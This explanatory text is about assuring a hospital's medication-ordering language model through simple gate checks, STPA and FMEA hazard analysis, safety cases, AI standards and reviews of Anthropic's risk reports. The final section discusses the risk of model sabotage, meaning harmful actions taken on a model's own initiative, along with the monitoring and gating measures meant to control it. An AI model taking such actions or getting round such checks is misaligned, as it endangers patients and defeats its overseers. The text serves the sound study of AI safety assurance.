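**Checks that don't learn.** A short program that compares doses with a ceiling has no training data to share with a language model. It can still fail on the same inputs, but its simplicity permits a better argument than multiplying failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex component A with a known failure rate and a component B so simple that it may have no faults at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, state the resulting bound:

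P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

A and B can fail together only if B is imperfect, and the bound is calculated for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because whether B has a fault doesn't change from one input to the next.

Suppose the hospital's model exceeds the dose ceiling in one draft in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the ceiling program is perfect. The probability that an excessive dose gets through is then at most one in 100,000 per draft. If they knew only that the program fails on 1% of inputs, they could not multiply the two failure rates, because the program might fail on the same inputs as the model.

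The 99% figure is a judgment that engineers have to defend with proofs, reviews and tests, which is hard to do for anything much more complicated than a ceiling. Few people would make that judgment about a neural network with billions of adjustable values. Simple checks also have some experimental support, such as the rule-based checker that outperformed a language model on MATH-500.

A checking program with no faults in its code can still fail if its inputs are wrong. If the dose ceiling depends on the patient's weight and someone entered 70 kilograms instead of 17, the model and the checking program will both use 70. The model may then draft an adult dose for a small child, and the program will approve it.

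## Choosing the checks and arguing that they suffice

If someone typed a child's weight as 70 kilograms instead of 17, a program could catch the error by comparing the weight with the child's age. The check takes only a few lines of code, but somebody first has to think of the error. Engineers search for such errors through hazard analysis, a structured way of asking how a system could cause harm. They then have to show that the checks they chose are enough, usually in a document called a safety case.

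### Starting from parts or starting from losses

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start by listing a system's components, then ask how each could fail and trace the consequences. They often score each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, and address the highest-scoring failures first. In the hospital, one entry might be that the allergy database goes offline, so the gate has nothing to compare a draft with. Somebody then has to decide whether the gate should block every draft or let them all through.

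FMEA works less well when no part fails. Suppose the pharmacists stop looking for drug interactions because they believe the gate checks for them, while the gate's designers left interactions to the pharmacists. The gate and the pharmacists both work as specified, and a dangerous combination reaches the patient. An analyst could add "pharmacist misses an interaction" to the list of failures, but going through a list of parts doesn't prompt anyone to ask who is responsible for checking interactions.

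An analyst using STPA, the method in the *STPA Handbook*, starts from the losses people want to prevent and works out how commands within the system could lead to them. The method grew out of Leveson's argument that safety is a property of the whole system. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during takeoff, so a working brake can still receive an unsafe command. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the method can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss.

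STPA assumes the worst case and ignores existing safeguards, so it produces a long list of dangers without estimating how likely each one is. FMEA's scores are often guesses, but they at least help a hospital decide what to fix first, so the two methods work well together.

### Four steps for a medication order

Here is a small STPA of the hospital's drafting system. A real one would involve doctors, nurses and pharmacists and run to many pages.

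**Losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent is the death or injury of a patient. Two hazards can lead to it:

- H-1: A patient has an active order for a drug or dose that the patient's body cannot tolerate.
- H-2: A patient who urgently needs a drug has no active order for it.

The safety constraint for H-2 is that every patient who urgently needs a drug must have an active order for it. Without H-2, the best design would be a gate that rejects everything.

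The analyst now draws the control structure, which shows what each person or component controls and what information comes back. The model submits a draft, the gate releases or rejects it, a pharmacist approves it, and a nurse gives the drug. Test results and the nurse's observations go into the chart, which the model and the gate both read. The drawing shows no way for the pharmacist to learn which rules the gate applied. That gap could cause the confusion over interactions.

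**Unsafe control actions.** A control action is a command, and it is unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in a particular context. The handbook lists four ways this can happen: a controller doesn't give a needed command, gives a harmful one, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops one too soon or continues it too long.

| What goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Check it calls for |
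|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model submits no antibiotic order when a patient has sepsis | H-2 | A timer that alerts a doctor if test results suggest sepsis and no order follows within the hour |
| Given | The model submits a penicillin order when the patient is allergic to penicillin | H-1 | A comparison with the allergy record, and a question to the patient before the first dose |
| Given in too large an amount | The model submits a full dose when the patient's kidneys are failing | H-1 | A dose ceiling that depends on the latest kidney test |
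| Given too late | The gate releases a potassium order after a newer blood test has shown too much potassium | H-1 | A second look at the chart at the moment of release |
| Lasts too long | The model keeps a blood thinner active when the patient is about to have surgery | H-1 | A search for active blood thinners whenever someone books an operation |
| Given | The pharmacist approves an order when it interacts with another of the patient's drugs | H-1 | An interaction check, and a screen showing which rules the gate did and did not apply |

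No gate can catch the missing antibiotic, because there is no draft to examine. A team that chose its checks by asking what could be wrong with a draft would probably never think of the timer.

The handbook says that the context should describe the true state of the world, not what a controller believes about it. The penicillin entry should therefore say "when the patient is allergic", so that the analyst has to ask how the hospital would find out about the allergy. An analyst who wrote "when the chart lists an allergy" would be satisfied with a comparison against the chart.

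According to the handbook, the four categories are provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook a context, such as a herbal remedy that the patient buys at a supermarket.

**Loss scenarios.** The last step asks why each unsafe action might happen. The model might submit penicillin for an allergic patient because:

- it overlooked the entry in the allergy field;
- a nurse typed the allergy into a free-text note;
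- nobody asked the patient;
- somebody recorded the allergy after the model wrote the draft.

Comparing the draft with the allergy field addresses the first cause, and also the last if the gate rereads the field at release. If the allergy is recorded only in a free-text note, the check has to search the notes, and if nobody asked about allergies, someone has to ask. The handbook also covers how a correct command could go wrong afterwards. For example, a nurse might give a correctly ordered drug to the wrong patient. Scanning wristbands can guard against this, however good the model is.

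### An analysis tool that analysed itself

Hazard analysis is long and repetitive, so engineers increasingly ask language models to draft it. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that a tool that drafts hazard analyses can itself contribute to an accident, and they applied STPA to their own tool.

In the tool, a language model proposes losses, hazards and controllers. An ordinary program then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it cannot skip a type unnoticed. Eight validators check for faults such as vague wording. A voting step can compare the analyses of several models, and an export gate blocks the PDF and email versions of a report while errors remain. An engineer can override the gate by writing down a reason, and can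 always read the failed report to repair it.

The analysis treated the model, the validators, the voting step, the gate and the engineer as controllers. Among the hazards it found were:

- a call to the model that nobody logged;
- a change of model version or instructions between runs that nobody noticed;
- a report emailed with validation errors unresolved;
- a system description that someone had tampered with to steer the analysis;
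- a voting step that reported total disagreement because two models had given the same controller different names.

The original version of the voting step matched items by their identifiers, and it reported 100% disagreement when the models used synonyms. The new version compares the words in each item, but a comparison by meaning matched 43 to 61 percentage points more of the losses, hazards, unsafe actions and constraints. The voting step therefore still reports a good deal of false disagreement.

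Tetteh and colleagues used the hazards to derive eight constraints on the tool, such as logging every call, and linked each constraint to the code that enforces it. They then tested whether language models analysing the tool would arrive at the same eight. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together mentioned all eight, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mentioned three. The models' instructions already contained the eight constraints, so the test was not blind. The same instructions produced almost no mentions of the constraints when the models analysed a car's emergency brake, so the models were at least not repeating them in every analysis.

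Runs without any such instructions provide better evidence. In those runs, the GPT-4o pair mentioned an average of 4.7 of the eight constraints over three runs, compared with 3.0 when it had the full instructions. So the hazards do seem to follow from the tool's design. An earlier experiment had suggested that stronger instructions led to more mentions, but Tetteh and colleagues report that they could not reproduce that result. All these counts come from keyword matching, which can miss a paraphrase.

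They also wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. A set of 21 rules for doing the analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest had no measurable effect, and neither did adding the eight constraints. It is unsurprising that the constraints had no measurable effect, because a single request doesn't test the log or the export gate, but the study therefore has no evidence that they prevent bad reports in practice. No practising safety engineers scored the answers, so the scores reflect the researchers' own idea of a safe answer.

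The choice of model greatly changed the tool's results, from 45 unsafe control actions per system with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a team with the shorter one could easily miss something. The validators also mostly check form. The requirement "The pump controller SHALL stop the infusion within 200 hours of an alarm" might well pass because it names a responsible controller and can be measured, even though the patient would die well before the deadline.

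### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

The hospital can use a hazard analysis to decide what to check, but the analysis doesn't show whether the installed checks are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), safety cases developed in response to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

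Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump, where the main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". A design document identifies the pump, and the user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers then split the main claim into one claim for each hazard: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. They keep splitting until a piece of evidence, such as a test result, can support each claim directly.

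A critic can challenge any part of this structure. Suppose the hospital claims that its gate never releases an order above the dose ceiling, and offers a million test drafts as evidence. A critic who finds a released order above the ceiling has refuted the claim, which engineers call a rebuttal. If the hospital has rewritten the gate since the tests, the claim may still be true, but the tests no longer support it. Pointing this out attacks the argument, which engineers call undercutting. The evidence may also be wrong, for example if the program that counted violations had a bug.

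Hawkins proposes putting the reasons for trusting the evidence in a separate "confidence argument", so that pages about staff training and test software don't obscure the explanation of how the system prevents harm. Each time the writers split a claim into smaller ones, Hawkins's method also has them look for reasons the new claims might be false.

### A safety case for the gated model

Suppose the hospital claims that its drafting system is acceptably safe for routine orders on adult wards, meaning that it causes no more serious injuries than doctors did when they wrote the orders themselves. A much shortened safety case might contain these claims:

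| Claim | Rests mainly on | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No order reaches a nurse without passing the gate | The gate: access rights, and a test of every route | An emergency screen with its own connection to the pharmacy |
| No released order exceeds the ceiling for the recorded weight and kidney function | The gate: a proof about a short program | Another program that changes the dose after release |
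| The ceilings suit these patients | Judgement: a review by pharmacists | A new guideline, or children moved to an adult ward |
| The system misses an urgent antibiotic in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sepsis cases | Tests: 3,000 past cases without a miss | Patients who differ from the past cases |
| A doctor sees every rejected urgent draft within 30 minutes | Tests: drills on day and night shifts | A staff shortage |
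| The hazard analysis missed nothing serious | Judgement: an independent review | An injury of a kind that nobody listed |

The proof is the strongest evidence in the table, but it supports only a narrow claim. A second proof of the same property would hardly make patients safer, but a better review of the hazard list might.

Writing the safety case can also show that the evidence falls short. If the hospital treats 500 sepsis patients a year, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 allows one missed antibiotic every two years. Suppose the doctors used to miss one every ten years, or 1 in 5,000. By the rule of 3/n, the hospital would need about 15,000 test cases without a miss to show that the model does as well, which is 30 years of its own patients. It could use cases from other hospitals, but it would have to argue that their patients are similar. It would probably do better to rely on the timer, which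 is simple enough to test thoroughly and works no matter why the model failed to submit an order. The safety case can change the design in this way only if the hospital writes it before the design is final.

### The Nimrod and the danger of arguing for safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review of the accident, recounts that the design flaws were 30 years old and that contractors had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in 2004 and 2005. The safety case produced a lot of paperwork to show that the Nimrod was safe but missed obvious risks, and the review called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

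Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod aircraft. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Starting there invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Hawkins lists two related complaints, that teams often write the case when the system is finished and changes are expensive, and that they may treat it as paperwork for a regulator. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

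Leveson's alternative is to require a specific process. In *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list message, Leveson argues that people who must follow a set process can't choose which information to give the regulator, so confirmation bias can't affect what the regulator sees. This seems too strong. The penicillin example shows that a team following STPA still chooses how to word each context, and a team that wants to finish early can choose contexts that its existing checks already cover. But a fixed process does make omissions easier to see, because an empty cell in a table is more noticeable than a missing paragraph.

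The strongest published reply is *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, by Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the UK's safety case rules for offshore oil after Piper Alpha and so had a stake in the question. Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem but says this is why regulators in Britain and Australia challenge each case so rigorously. Wilkinson also notes that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. Leveson had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this claim in Leveson's paper and says that North Sea data do not support it.

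The evidence in favour of safety cases is also thin. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review that found good support for the view that they improve hazard identification, but mixed opinions about their effect on safety culture. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, so it is hard to tell how many of them safety cases have prevented.

The Nimrod accident supports both sides of the debate over safety cases. According to Hawkins, the review also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. A good safety case might therefore have saved 14 lives, although a bad one can be worse than none because it reassures people. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but regard confirmation bias as a credible risk.

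The hospital should use both methods, doing the STPA first and then requiring the safety case to answer every unsafe control action in the table. If the author of the safety case avoids mentioning the missing antibiotic, there will then be a visible gap.

### What the standards ask

Standards for AI in safety functions are recent, and some older standards for safety systems forbid AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI published in January 2024, describes methods and risks but does not impose requirements. It sorts AI components by what they do and by how well engineers know how to assure their safety.

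Usage level A1, the most demanding, covers AI components that make automatic decisions within a safety function. At level C, the component is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, the designers have separated the component from the safety function well enough that it has no effect. The report also defines three technology classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody yet knows of adequate methods. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

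The hospital could use the scheme as a guide, though it would also have to follow the rules for medical devices. Its language model is outside the gate, but a worse model sends the gate more bad drafts, which suggests level C. If the model is also in Class III, the report offers no adequate method at level C, but existing methods would apply at level D. The hospital therefore has a strong reason to make the gate sound, since level D would be hard to justify with a gate that accepts 5% of bad drafts.

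The ISO/IEC report allows a monitor to use AI, as Waymo's validation layer does, but says that developers then have to consider how independent the monitor is from what it monitors. It also warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter. The developer's acceptance criteria should be part of an overall argument, which can be an assurance case, a category that includes safety cases.

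Two other documents deal mainly with vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on AI to the existing safety standards for cars and calls for an argument that the AI component is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address. The standard does not set a pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles, so the developer has to propose a criterion and defend it.

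ISO/IEC is developing firmer rules in TS 22440, a technical specification on the same subject as the 2024 report. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for using AI within safety functions, for using conventional safety functions to protect against an AI system, and for using AI to develop safety functions. A gate around a language model falls under the second use. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

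### Risk reports from an AI developer

Anthropic's risk reports have several features of a safety case. In a 2025 pilot report, the company argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic first gave general reasons for reassurance, judged them insufficient alone, and then analysed one by one the most important ways sabotage could happen. This last step resembles the split by hazard in the insulin pump example.

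METR, an outside reviewer, also challenged the argument. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw an unredacted draft of the report and obtained further evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR and an internal Anthropic team both endorsed the risk estimate but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence.

In the pilot, unlike in the insulin pump's safety case, Anthropic did not argue that the risk had fallen to a level fixed in advance, which is partly why it called the document a risk report. Without such a level, readers have to decide for themselves whether "very low" is low enough. The third version of Anthropic's safety policy has a similar gap. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that it replaced a system of fixed safety levels with a demand for arguments that make a strong case for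 safety. The company acknowledges that this leaves flexibility and that people will disagree about what counts as strong. The old levels were meant to constrain the company, and an argument that it judges for itself constrains it less.

The reports also include bad news. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found that the August 2026 report disclosed a good deal of new information that Anthropic did not have to reveal, some of it alarming. A team with a strong confirmation bias would probably have left that out. But thezvi can judge only what Anthropic chose to include, and all these reports come from one developer, so they don't show what is normal in the industry.

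The clearest example of a failed argument is in a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are known to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, which could also be dangerous.

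In safety-case terms, METR undercut Anthropic's argument without rebutting its claim that the risk was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence became informative only after people had used the model for some time, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.
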